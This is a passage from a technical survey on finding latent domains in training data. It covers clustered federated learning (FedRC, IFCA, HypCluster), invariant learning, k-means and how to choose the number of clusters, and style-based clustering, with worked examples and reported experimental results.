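Client c has weight w_cj in cluster j, and its weights across all clusters add up to 1. P_j(y|x) is the probability that model j gives to the correct label, and P_j(y) is the frequency of that label in cluster j. The algorithm estimates this frequency from the data currently assigned to the cluster.

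For example, suppose half the clients have only pictures of cats and the other half only pictures of dogs. If we separate them, each model always gives the correct label probability 1, but that label also has frequency 1 in its cluster, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A single cluster with a perfect classifier has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 and a score of about 0.69, so keeping the clients together scores higher. The ordinary training loss is zero in both cases. If some pictures were ambiguous, it would be lower for the useless split.

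In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 images among 300 clients with different mixes of classes. Some clients had corrupted images. Half of all clients kept the true labels, a quarter had the class numbers in reverse order, and a quarter had them shifted by one. FedRC reached 62.7% accuracy on the training clients and 63.8% on held-out clients with equal numbers of each class. A single federated model reached about 30% on both. IFCA, a standard method that assigns each client to the model with the lowest loss, reached 43.8% on the training clients but only 26.6% on the held-out ones. The researchers attribute such gaps to models fitting the training clients' data too closely.

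They also tested each kind of shift separately. The table shows accuracy on balanced held-out data.

| Difference between clients | Single model | IFCA | FedRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 79.3% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Label frequencies only | 65.8% | 14.8% | 70.6% |
| Input-output relation only | 33.0% | 77.9% | 78.0% |

These results support the argument, since separate models gave a large gain only under concept shift. But overfitting to label frequencies probably doesn't fully explain IFCA's collapse, because under label shift its accuracy was also low on the training clients, at 36.7% compared with 65.9% for the single model.

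The score can also help to choose the number of clusters, because there is little reason to separate clients whose labels don't conflict. The method started with six models, deleted any that received less than 5% of the data, and kept three, which matched the three ways of labelling. *FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025) applies the same principle to data that changes over time. It describes each client by a model's average output for each class, which doesn't depend on how many examples of the class the client has. If a client's description moves to another cluster, the client trains only on its new data. Otherwise, it keeps using its old data as well.

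Under label shift, one decision boundary is strictly sufficient only for unambiguous inputs, which excludes cases like the blurred kangaroo. Ambiguous inputs still don't require separate models. If we know the client's label frequencies, we can correct a universal model with Bayes' rule. We multiply its probability for each label by the client's frequency for that label, divide by the label's overall frequency, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

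The result also depends on the test, because held-out clients with equal numbers of each class favour a method that ignores label frequencies, while a real client may keep seeing its usual mix. In the main experiment, a method that personalises a model for each client reached 83.1% accuracy on the training clients but 22.0% on the balanced held-out clients. Fine-tuning FedRC's models for one pass over each client's data gave 82.8% and 65.3%, so it may be possible to group clients by concept first and then adapt to their label frequencies.

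A later comparison by Fenoglio and colleagues, averaged over four kinds of shift at eight levels of severity, was much less favourable to FedRC. On CIFAR-10, FedRC reached 17.3% accuracy, a single federated model 30.9%, and their own method, FLUX, 38.6%. FLUX separates clients whose data distributions differ in any way, including in label frequencies. The results cast doubt on FedRC's reliability, but they don't isolate the effect of its clustering principle, because the two methods also search for clusters differently.

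### Finding domains to train one model

Other researchers look for latent domains to train a single model that works in all of them. Invariant learning assumes that some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while others are spurious because their relation to the label changes. For example, the shape of a handwritten digit reliably indicates which digit it is, but the colour of the ink might predict the digit in one data set and be misleading in another.

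The method in Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, groups examples using side information such as time or place. It solves

$$\min_{\Phi,f}\ \max_{g,\,f_1,\dots,f_k}\ R(f,\Phi)+\lambda\Big(R(f,\Phi)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j(f_j,\Phi)\Big)$$

Φ selects the features, and R(f, Φ) is the average loss of a shared classifier f that uses them. R_j is group j's contribution to the average loss when the group has its own classifier. λ weights the bracketed term, which measures how much separate classifiers would improve on the shared one. The method searches for the grouping that maximizes this improvement, then for features that leave little improvement under any grouping.

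When the features and the shared classifier are fixed, R(f, Φ) is the same for every grouping, so the search for groups minimises the total loss of the separate classifiers, as the objective at the start of this section does. Invariant learning then discards the features that cause the differences between groups, whereas training separate models uses those differences.

*Domain Invariant Learning for Gaussian Processes and Bayesian Exploration* (Zhao, Bian and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to Gaussian processes, which predict a number along with its uncertainty. The method divides the training data into the two domains where a shared model looks least stable, then trains one model to be stable across both. On housing data, its error in the hardest of four test domains was 0.54, compared with 0.99 for an ordinary Gaussian process.

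Inputs and labels alone are not always enough to identify which features are invariant. Lin and colleagues give an example with two binary features, A and B, and two domains of equal size. In the pooled data, A agrees with the label 75% of the time and B agrees 85% of the time. A's agreement rate could be 75% in both domains, while B's is 80% in one and 90% in the other. Alternatively, B's rate could be 85% in both domains, while A's is 70% in one and 80% in the other. Both processes produce the same pooled distribution, so more pooled data would not distinguish them, but domain labels would show which feature's agreement rate changes.

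They proved that this ambiguity is general. For any pooled distribution of the kind they study, another process with different invariant features produces the same distribution. The result covers methods that receive only inputs and labels and make no further assumptions. Methods with extra assumptions can work if those assumptions are true. The result also doesn't rule out finding useful clusters, or training separate models that predict well on more data from the same domains.

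An experiment with coloured digits shows the risk of inferring domains from an ordinary model's errors, as a method called EIIL does. EIIL reached 67.2% accuracy when shape was the invariant feature, but 17.8% when colour was. A method given the true domains reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

Side information can resolve the ambiguity if it meets two conditions. It must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, and it must allow some grouping in which each spurious feature's relation to the label differs between groups. Lin and colleagues proved that, under their technical assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for their method to work. Grouping by the label violates the first condition, and so does assigning each example to a group without restriction.

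The researchers tested this on a face-recognition task, predicting whether a person is smiling when gender is a misleading clue. With seven other annotations as side information, such as age and eyeglasses, accuracy in the worst test condition rose from 47.6% to 67.3%. With only one annotation, it stayed at 47.6%. A method given the gender groups reached 75.0%. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that even true domain labels may not be enough if the domains are too alike, because spurious features are then statistically impossible to separate from invariant ones.

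A client's identity could also serve as side information, but under concept shift it violates the first condition because the correct answer depends on who is asking. The four users have no common rule for invariant learning to find.

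## Clustering learned embeddings

A simple way to look for latent domains is to cluster embeddings and then train a separate model on each cluster. Clustering is fast because it doesn't check how well any model fits, but it can find only differences that the embeddings capture.

### From raw data to separate models

A trained network turns each example into an embedding. To partition clients rather than examples, the developer averages each client's embeddings, so a client with 10,000 photographs and a client with 50 each become one point. Because averaging discards the spread of the embeddings, a client with half very dark and half very bright photographs may end up in the same place as one whose photographs are all moderately lit. Appending the standard deviation of each coordinate to the average would separate them.

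The next step is to normalise the embeddings. K-means sums squared differences over all coordinates, so a coordinate that varies by hundreds would outweigh one that varies by less than 1. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives all coordinates equal influence. Another option is to scale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

K-means then finds k clusters, and the developer trains one model on each cluster's data, either from scratch or by fine-tuning a copy of a shared model. The system embeds and normalises a new example in the same way as the training data and passes it to the model whose cluster centre is nearest. For a new client, it uses the average of the client's embeddings, which requires no labels. Even an example from a domain unlike any in the training data has a nearest centre, so an unusually large distance should count as a warning that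 no model may suit the example.

Choosing the wrong cluster centre can cancel the benefit of clustering. In *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization*, Thomas, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained a single image classifier that receives the nearest centre as an extra input. Its accuracy on new domains, averaged over four image collections, was 69.4%, compared with 68.0% for an ordinary classifier that used no clusters. With a randomly chosen centre, accuracy was 67.1%.

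### How k-means works

For centres c₁, …, c_k, the total squared distance that k-means minimises is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j}\ |x_i-c_j|^2$$

The standard method, Lloyd's algorithm, dates from 1957. It starts with k centres and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can raise the cost. In the first step, a point changes clusters only if another centre is closer, so its own contribution falls and the others stay the same. For the second step, take a cluster of m points with mean μ. Blömer, Lammersen and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of the k-Means Algorithm*, use the following identity, which holds for any centre c:

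$$\sum_{i}|x_i-c|^2=\sum_{i}|x_i-\mu|^2+m\,|c-\mu|^2$$

The last term is zero if c is the mean and positive otherwise, so no other centre has a lower cost. The algorithm must eventually stop, because there are only finitely many ways to assign the points and the cost falls every time the assignment changes. (This assumes that a point stays where it is when two centres are equally close.)

For example, suppose six clients have one-dimensional embeddings at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and the algorithm starts with centres at 0 and 1.

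| Step | Centres | Clusters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign points | 0 and 1 | {0} and {1, 2, 8, 9, 10} | 195 |
| Move centres | 0 and 6 | {0} and {1, 2, 8, 9, 10} | 70 |
| Assign points | 0 and 6 | {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10} | 34 |
| Move centres | 1 and 9 | {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10} | 4 |

Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. Here it has found the best partition, even though both starting centres were in the same group.

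k-means doesn't always find the best partition. With k = 3 and points at 0, 10, 21 and 22, the best partition puts 21 and 22 together, and its squared error (the sum of squared distances from each point to its cluster's centre) is 0.5. But if the algorithm starts with centres at 0, 21 and 22, the point at 10 joins the one at 0, their centre moves to 5, and the algorithm stops with a squared error of 50. Blömer and colleagues describe a similar example in which the ratio between the two errors can be as large as we like.

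### Choosing the starting centres

K-means++ chooses starting centres that are far apart. It picks the first centre from the data points with equal probability. It then picks each further centre with probability proportional to a point's squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen.

Suppose the first centre in the four-point example is 0. The squared distances of the other points are 100, 441 and 484, so the second centre is 21 or 22 with a probability of about 90%. If it is 21, the squared distances to the nearest centre are 100 for the point at 10 and 1 for the point at 22. The third centre is therefore 10 with a probability of 100/101, which leads to the best partition. Over all possible choices, k-means++ leads to the bad partition about 1% of the time, compared with half the time when three of the four points are chosen uniformly at random.

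Squared distances also make outliers likely to be chosen as centres, so developers usually run the whole procedure several times and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance from points to their nearest centres. Reddy (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of k-means++*, calculated the tightest bound on the expected total that holds for every data set. With ten centres, for instance, the expected total is at most about 7.9 times the minimum.

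### How many clusters

The lowest achievable value of the k-means objective keeps falling as k grows, so it can't be used directly to choose k. Adding a new centre at any point reduces that point's contribution to zero and doesn't increase any other point's. For the six clients, the lowest values for one to six clusters are 100, 4, 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.

The elbow method plots these costs and picks the k after which the curve flattens. Here it picks two, which is sensible, but the curve also bends when there are no clusters. If many points are spread evenly along a line, the cost with k clusters is 1/k² of the cost with one, so a cost of 100 falls to 25, 11, 6 and 4 as k rises from 1 to 5. Schubert (2022) shows in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that the plots for three well-separated clusters, uniform data and a single round blob look much alike. Stretching an axis of the plot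 can also move the apparent elbow.

The silhouette score compares a point's average distance a to the other members of its cluster with its average distance b to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which is close to 1 if the point is much nearer to its own cluster. Averaged over the six clients, the score is 0.83 for two clusters and 0.49 for three, if a client alone in its cluster counts as 0. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so it can never tell a developer not to split the data. In Schubert's tests it chose four clusters for uniform data and three for the single blob. On data with 25 blobs, some of which touched, it chose 21.

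Both methods measure only the geometry of the embeddings. Suppose the first three clients take photographs in dim light and the other three in bright light, but the same rule determines every photograph's label. Two clusters fit the embeddings very well, yet a universal model may be better because it learns from twice as much data as each cluster's model. Neither the k-means cost nor the silhouette score reflects the noise, the number of examples or how much the groups' labeling rules conflict.

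The developer can choose the number of clusters, k, by held-out loss, which tests the clustering, the models and the routing together. The developer sets aside some clients, then clusters the rest and trains the models for each candidate k, including k = 1. Each held-out client is assigned to the model with the nearest cluster centre, and the developer picks the k with the lowest average loss. That loss will slightly understate the loss on new clients because it is the lowest of several, so the final test needs other clients. The main drawback is the amount of training, since trying every k from one to six takes six training runs and 21 models in total.

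The best k doesn't have to match the number of real domains. Thomas and colleagues found that accuracy rose until there were about eight clusters per object category, then fell. For a collection with seven categories and three training domains, that means 56 clusters. Their method trains a single classifier on all the data regardless of k, so it can use many more clusters than a system that trains a separate model for each cluster.

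### What the embeddings emphasise

A data set can be divided in many reasonable ways, and the embeddings largely determine which one k-means finds. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) labelled each page in a 200-billion-token collection of web text with one of 24 topics, such as health or history, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. A large language model labelled a sample of the pages, and small classifiers trained to imitate it labelled the rest. Separately, the researchers embedded the pages and ran k-means with k = 24.

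They compared the clusters with the labels using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two labellings are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(A;B)=\frac{2\,I(A;B)}{H(A)+H(B)}$$

H(A) is the uncertainty about a page's label in labelling A, and I(A;B) is how much knowing its label in B reduces that uncertainty. The clusters scored about 0.46 with topic and 0.13 with format. Topic and format scored 0.10 with each other, so a page's cluster was only slightly more informative about its format than its topic was. Using 576 clusters changed the scores by no more than 0.03.

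K-means tends to split data by whatever accounts for most of the squared distance. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for topic, which is 3 or −3, and one for format, which is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. With two clusters, splitting by topic leaves a mean squared distance to the cluster centre of 1, while splitting by format leaves 9. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would make the two splits equally good. In real embeddings, topic and format are usually spread over many of the same coordinates, so this correction doesn't work. The embeddings may still contain information about format. Wettig and colleagues made their format classifier by further training the same network that produced the embeddings.

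The clusters were still useful. Wettig and colleagues used each way of dividing the data to choose a better mixture of training pages, then trained a single language model on each mixture. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 51.6% with the original mixture, 53.2% with the mixture based on clusters, 53.7% with topics and 53.4% with formats. Combining topics and formats gave 54.6%, which suggests that formats captured something that topics missed. The experiment did not test whether training 24 separate models would do better.

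### Clustering by style

An image classifier's embeddings usually emphasise the object in the picture, because the classifier learned to recognise objects. Around 2020, several researchers looked for features that emphasise the kind of picture instead.

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a set of grids, called channels, and each channel records how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, appears at each position. For a channel with values z_hw on a grid of height H and width W, the style features are the mean and the standard deviation:

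$$\mu=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}z_{hw},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(z_{hw}-\mu)^2}$$

These numbers measure how much of a pattern an image contains but not where it appears. A street has the same outlines by day and by night, but a channel that responds to bright blue has a much higher mean by day.

Matsuura and Harada (2020), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, ran k-means on style features from the lower layers of a network and used the clusters to train one shared classifier. They trained a second network to predict an image's cluster from the classifier's internal features, and trained the classifier to make this prediction difficult so that it would rely less on style.

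With three clusters, the method averaged 74.4% accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, when trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Ordinary training averaged 72.3%. Clustering a layer's raw outputs instead of their means and standard deviations gave only 72.5%. Using the true style labels instead of clusters gave 74.1%, about the same as the method's result. The clusters also matched the true styles much better than they matched the object categories. On VLCS, which contains only photographs, the gain was at most half a percentage point.

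Müller and colleagues found that knowing the style of a picture in PACS doesn't help to name the object in it, so removing style makes sense for this dataset. For the same reason, these results give little support to training a separate model for each style.

In *Discover, Hallucinate, and Adapt*, Park, Woo and colleagues (2021) applied style clustering to driving scenes. The task was to label every pixel of a street image as road, car, sky and so on. The labelled training images came from a video game, and the unlabelled ones were real photographs taken in rain, snow and cloudy weather. With k = 3, the clusters were night, clear blue sky and cloudy, which did not match the weather categories.

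The clusters still improved the results, which were scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on the game images alone scored 26.4, and a standard method that adapted the model to all the real images as one group scored 29.3. Adapting to each cluster separately scored 31.1, and also redrawing the game images in each cluster's style raised this to 32.3. The standard method mostly improved results on daytime images, which resemble the game, and became worse at dawn and night scenes as training went on. Adapting to the clusters again produced a single model for all conditions.

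In these tests, three clusters gave slightly better results than two, four or five. The silhouette score was highest with two or three clusters, so it can be a reasonable guide to the number of clusters when the embeddings already emphasise the right differences.

Thomas and colleagues instead removed the unwanted information from ordinary embeddings. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. They assumed that the first directions mainly reflect the object category, the middle ones the domain and the last ones noise, and they clustered using only the middle ones. On PACS, dropping the first few directions made the category much harder to predict from what remained and the domain easier to predict. Without this step, the classifier's average accuracy fell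 from 69.4% to 68.5%, only half a point above ordinary training.

### Clusters that drift during training

Embeddings from a network that is still learning change from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. Clustering them again can help, because the network gets better at telling domains apart. In Matsuura and Harada's experiments, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.6% when they kept the first clusters throughout. But k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 1 in one epoch may be cluster 3 in the next. Matsuura and Harada therefore renumbered the new clusters to match the old ones on as many images as possible.

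Renumbering doesn't help if the groups change because of outliers or small shifts in the embeddings. Chen, Xia and Wang (2026), in *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting*, try to prevent this by clustering small groups of images instead of individual ones. Their method starts with all the images in one group, or "ball", and repeatedly splits balls in two. It rejects a split if the average distance from an image to the centre of its ball would rise by 5% or more. It then runs k-means on the centres of the balls and assigns each image to its ball's cluster. An unusual image can shift the centre of its own ball, but it has less direct influence on the final clusters.

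The researchers used the clusters to train one model that counts the people in a photograph. They trained it on one collection of photographs and tested it on others. The table shows the average error in the count for two of the six tests.

| Training and test collections | Random groups | K-means | Granular balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A, then ShanghaiTech B | 12.8 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| ShanghaiTech B, then UCF-QNRF | 169.2 | 166.1 | 160.3 |

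The new method had the lowest average error in all six tests. In the first test shown, k-means was no better than random groups, so clustering alone was not enough to improve the model. The advantage of the granular balls depended on k. In that test, the error was 11.1 with four clusters, but with three and five it rose to 12.8 and 12.6, both about the same as with four random groups. Lower errors are only indirect evidence that the clusters were more stable.

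Drift in the embeddings does more harm when each cluster has its own model, because an image that changes clusters is then used to train a different model. The easiest solution is to compute the embeddings once, with a fixed network.

### When similar inputs belong apart

Grouping images by visual similarity can separate them by the wrong feature. For example, a caterpillar looks more like a caterpillar of another species than like the butterfly it will become. *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift* (Roberts, Mani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an algorithm could separate two species without labels, using photographs of caterpillars and adults of both. A strong method based on visual similarity reached about 59% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers suspect that it separated caterpillars from adults instead.

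The proposed method uses the places where the photographs were taken. If a species is common in a place, its caterpillars and butterflies should both be common there. Suppose two places have the same number of photographs, and species A makes up 80% of those from the first and 20% of those from the second. A photograph of species A then has an 80% chance of coming from the first place, whichever stage it shows. The method trains a network to estimate these chances from the image and clusters the estimates, so caterpillars and butterflies of the same species end up close together.

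The method reached 86% to 95% accuracy in simulated places with very different mixtures of species, but only 61% to 68% with more similar mixtures. It requires the location of each photograph, the number of species, and at least as many places as species. It finds hidden classes in known domains, so it doesn't solve the latent-domain problem. But it shows that a different embedding of the same images can reveal a grouping that visual similarity doesn't.

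Under pure concept shift, all clients have the same input distribution, so no embedding of the inputs can separate the domains. The clients' average embeddings would differ slightly by chance, and k-means would group the clients by those differences. More data would only bring the averages closer together.

The description of a client therefore has to capture how its labels relate to its inputs. For the four users with opposite slopes, the average of x times y is enough to separate them, because it is 2.5 for Ana and Ben and −2.5 for Carla and Dan. Adding the average label would not help, since it is 0 for all four.

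Fenoglio and colleagues use a more general version of this idea. Each client computes a short vector with one part for its inputs and another for the relation between inputs and labels. They designed the vectors so that the distance between two clients' vectors approximates the difference between their data distributions. During training, the server clusters the full vectors, so it can separate clients with conflicting labels. A new client without labels can supply only the first part, so the method can't route it under pure concept shift.

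## Alternating between assigning data and fitting models

Trying candidate models on a client's data is a direct way to learn how its labels relate to its inputs. But forming good groups requires good models, which must themselves be trained on good groups. Alternating optimisation starts with k rough models, then improves the groups and the models in turn.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

```
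choose k different starting models f_1, ..., f_k
repeat
    for each client c:
        g(c) <- the number of the model with the lowest loss on c's data
                (keep the old g(c) if its model ties for lowest)
    for each group j that has at least one client:
        f_j <- the model with the lowest total loss on group j's data
until no g(c) changes
```

Let J(g, f) be the total training loss when the clients follow the assignment g and the models are f. If one round changes g to g′ and f to f′, then

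$$J(g,f)\;\ge\;J(g',f)\;\ge\;J(g',f')$$

The first inequality holds because each client picks the model with the lowest loss on its data, and its old model was one of the options. The second holds because each refit minimizes the group's loss, and the group's old model was one of the candidates. The training loss therefore never rises.

The algorithm also stops. A client moves only if another model has a strictly lower loss, so J falls whenever the assignment changes. After an exact refit, J depends only on the partition, so the algorithm can't return to an earlier partition, and C clients can form at most k^C of them.

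K-means is the special case in which each client is a point, each model is a centre and the loss is the squared distance. Like k-means, the general algorithm can stop at a partition whose loss is many times the lowest possible. It stops there because the loss can't be lowered by reassigning clients while the models stay fixed or by refitting models while the groups stay fixed. Reaching a better partition may require moving several clients and changing several models at once, but each step changes only the groups or only the models.

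Exact refits are possible for linear regression but not for neural networks, which learn by small gradient steps. Small enough steps also lower a group's loss, so the argument still holds if every client takes part in every round. If only a sample of clients takes part, an update can raise the loss of the others.

### Two runs on the four users

As before, a line with slope w has a loss of 2.5(1 − w)² for Ana and Ben and 2.5(1 + w)² for Carla and Dan. The table shows the first round from three starting points.

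| Starting slopes | Ana's and Ben's losses | Carla's and Dan's losses | Slopes after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 2.025 and 3.025 | 3.025 and 2.025 | 1 and −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 and 10 | 22.5 and 40 | 0 and 3 |
| 0.9 and 1.5 | 0.025 and 0.625 | 9.025 and 15.625 | 0 and 1.5 |

Starting from 0.1 and −0.1, the algorithm finds the right groups immediately, although both lines fit poorly. This works because each assignment depends only on which line fits better.

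If the slopes start at 2 and 3, all four users choose the first line. Its slope becomes 0, the best compromise, and nobody trains the second line. In the next round, the slope of 0 has a loss of 2.5 for everyone, while the slope of 3 still has losses of 10 and 40. All users therefore choose the first line again, so the algorithm stops with the same loss as a universal model.

The third start also assigns everyone to the first line, but this time the algorithm recovers. Refitting gives the first line a slope of 0, which has a loss of 2.5 for Ana and Ben. The unused line, with a slope of 1.5, has a loss of 0.625 for them, so the algorithm moves them to it. The next refit gives slopes of 1 and −1.

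*The Dynamics of Collapse and Recovery in Clustered Federated Learning* (Sinha and Chatterjee, 2026) proves a general version of this for two groups in linear regression, assuming enough data to measure each group's loss exactly. A model stays unused forever if, for both groups, it is worse than both the other starting model and the pooled model. The slope of 3 meets this condition, but the slope of 1.5 does not. The paper also proves that the algorithm succeeds if the two models' distances from their own groups' true coefficients add up to less than the distance between the groups' coefficients. The slopes 0.1 and −0.1 meet this condition because their distances add up to 1.8 and the groups' coefficients are 2 apart.

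In their simulations, the risk grew with the spread of the random starting models around the pooled model, because when both models are far from both groups, one model is usually closer to both groups than the other is. At the largest spread, more than 80% of starts left one model permanently unused.

The simplest way to deal with bad starts is to try several random ones and keep the models with the lowest held-out loss. This becomes less effective as the number of groups, k, grows. Suppose the groups are equally common and we train each starting model on one randomly chosen client. The chance that the k clients all come from different groups is k!/k^k, which is 50% for two groups, 9% for four and 0.04% for ten. The algorithm can recover from some, but not all, of the other starts.

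Sinha and Chatterjee instead change the routing during training. Under one of their rules, a client trains its best model with 80% probability and its second-best with 20% probability. If the four users are stuck at slopes 0 and 3 and only Ana tries the second line, its slope becomes 1, Ben then joins her, and the groups separate. If Ana and Carla both try it, its slope becomes 0 and nothing improves. Using this rule for one round and then returning to the lowest-loss rule has about a 49% chance of freeing the four users.

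In the full method, each client learns by trial and error how often to use this rule. With 80 clients and linear models, the method recovered from every failed start that the researchers tested. Neural networks were harder because a neglected model needs many updates from the right clients before it can compete. In a test with handwritten digits, half the clients had their 6s and 9s turned upside down but kept the original labels. IFCA, the standard alternating method, never ended with two usable models. The new method did in 42 of 54 runs, using a version that coordinated the clients' first move and kept them on the neglected model for longer. Reaching two usable models took 612 rounds in the run that the paper describes in detail.

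### HypCluster and IFCA

In 2020, two teams independently published similar federated versions of the alternating algorithm. Mansour and colleagues called theirs HypCluster, and Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, called theirs IFCA, short for Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm. A round of IFCA has four steps:

1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them all k models.
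2. Each client computes the average loss of every model on its own data and picks the model with the lowest.
3. The client trains that model for a few gradient steps and sends back the result, along with the model's number.
4. For each model, the server averages the versions that it received.

Each client therefore downloads k models per round instead of one.

In another variant, the client sends back only a gradient, which describes how the loss would change with each parameter. For each model, the server adds up the gradients, divides by the total number of clients and takes one step. Because it divides by all clients rather than only those in the cluster, models for small clusters learn more slowly unless the step size compensates.

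HypCluster assigns clients by the same rule. Its server trains the starting models on a random sample of clients, whereas Ghosh and colleagues used random starts and several attempts. HypCluster also gives more weight to clients with more examples, and all clients choose their model once more after the last round.

Mansour and colleagues tested this approach on 100 simulated clients in four clusters, with 100 examples per client. The test loss fell from 3.6 with one model to 3.2 with two, 3.0 with three and 2.8 with four, the true number of clusters. With five models it was still 2.8.

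They also used handwritten characters from 3,400 people, 900 of whom they held out. With the writers in random order, HypCluster raised accuracy on the held-out writers from 82.9% to 85.7%. With the writers in their original order, the gain was larger, from 73.5% to 81.0%. The best runs with the original order had two clusters, and every held-out writer chose the same one, so the later writers in the file probably differ from most of the earlier ones.

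### What IFCA's theorem requires

Ghosh and colleagues proved that IFCA converges for linear regression if its starting models are good enough. Each of the k clusters has its own true coefficients w*_j. The p inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the noise is normal with variance s². The theorem uses three more quantities:

- Δ is the smallest distance between the true coefficients of two clusters.
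- q is the smallest cluster's share of the C clients.
- n is the number of fresh examples that each client uses to choose a model in each round. It uses another n to compute the gradient.

The main condition is that every starting model lies within Δ/4 of its own cluster's true coefficients. Each client needs at least on the order of (1 + s²/Δ²)² log C examples per round, and the smallest cluster needs at least on the order of p examples in total. The number of inputs must be at least on the order of log C, as must the number of clients in the smallest cluster. Δ must be at least on the order of the last two terms in the bound below.

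With high probability, one round then changes each model from w_j to a new w′_j with

$$|w'_j-w^*_j|\;\le\;\tfrac12\,|w_j-w^*_j|\;+\;a\,\frac{s}{q}\sqrt{\frac{p}{Cn}}\;+\;b\,\exp\!\Big(-c\,n\Big(\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+s^2}\Big)^{2}\Big)$$

where a, b and c are constants. The first term halves the distance to the truth, so ten rounds reduce the initial error about a thousandfold. The second is estimation error. If we knew the clusters in advance, it would be smaller by a factor of √q, apart from constants and logarithms. With ten equal clusters, not knowing them costs a factor of about three.

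The third term comes from clients that choose the wrong model. It falls exponentially with the number of examples per client, but adding more clients doesn't reduce it.

The starting condition is hard to meet without knowing roughly where the answer is. With two equal clusters, the best universal model lies halfway between them, Δ/2 from each, which is twice as far as the theorem allows. But the method can succeed without meeting the condition. For the four users, the condition would require starting slopes within 0.5 of the right ones, but the start at 0.1 and −0.1 succeeded even though each slope was 0.9 away.

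A second theorem covers other smooth and strongly convex losses. The starting models must be even closer to the true models, by a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves. The clusters must be at least on the order of n^(−1/5) apart, or C^(−1/6)n^(−1/3) if that is larger. The final error is on the order of 1/√(Cn) + 1/n, ignoring logarithms. This theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Both theorems assume fresh data in every round, which the researchers didn't use in their experiments.

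### How IFCA performed

The first experiments used linear models with 1,000 inputs. Each client had 100 examples, far too few to fit a model on its own data. Ghosh and colleagues counted a trial as a success if at least one of ten random starts ended close to the true coefficients. The success rate rose as they increased the distance between clusters, the number of clients or the data per client.

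They then made clusters by rotating images. They used four rotations for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two for CIFAR-10, upright and upside down. Each client's images all had the same rotation. The table shows test accuracy.

| Data | Clients | Images per client | IFCA | Single model | Separate model per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,800 | 50 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| MNIST | 2,400 | 100 | 95.1% | 88.7% | 73.7% |
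| MNIST | 1,200 | 200 | 95.3% | 89.7% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 500 | 81.5% | 77.9% | 34.0% |

IFCA did best in every case. On MNIST, its advantage over separate client models was smaller when clients had more data. However, each test client used the model with the lowest loss on its own labelled test images, so the experiment doesn't show how well routing would work without labels.

The gain over a single model may also depend on the networks being small. A larger single model could learn to handle most rotated images, because the rotation is usually clear from the image itself, although an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (Harshvardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2022) later reported a similar CIFAR-10 test with a stronger network and more images per client. The single model reached 88.1% and IFCA reached 87.6%.

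Brännvall tested how well IFCA recovers the true groups, using the true k and one random start per run. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance. IFCA scored 1 when the groups differed only in their inputs and when up to four groups had different names for the classes. It scored 0 when clients differed in several ways at once.

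### Computing a starting point

For linear regression, good starting models can be computed from the data. *Alternating Minimization for Mixed Linear Regression* (Yi, Caramanis and Sanghavi, 2013) studied a harder version of the problem, in which each example, rather than each client, comes from one of two unknown rules. The rules have coefficient vectors b₁ and b₂, both of length 1, and apply to fractions q₁ and q₂ of the examples. The inputs are standard normal and there is no noise.

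An answer y tends to be large, positive or negative, when the input x points along the coefficient vector that produced it. For any direction u of length 1, the average of y²(x·u)² over many examples is close to

$$1+2q_1(b_1\cdot u)^2+2q_2(b_2\cdot u)^2$$

This equals 1 in directions perpendicular to both coefficient vectors and is larger in the plane that contains them. Computing the top two eigenvectors identifies this plane. The method then places candidate vectors around a circle in the plane, tries every pair and starts from the pair with the lowest loss. Because the search is confined to a plane, the number of pairs doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

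Yi and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this start is close enough that each later round halves the error until the method recovers both vectors exactly. With p inputs, it needs on the order of p(log p)² examples, only slightly more than the number of unknown coefficients. The proof uses fresh examples in each round.

In a simulation with 10 inputs and 300 examples, their method recovered the exact answer within seven rounds in every trial, while the average error from random starts remained large. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the data, because the researchers also proved that the general problem is NP-hard.

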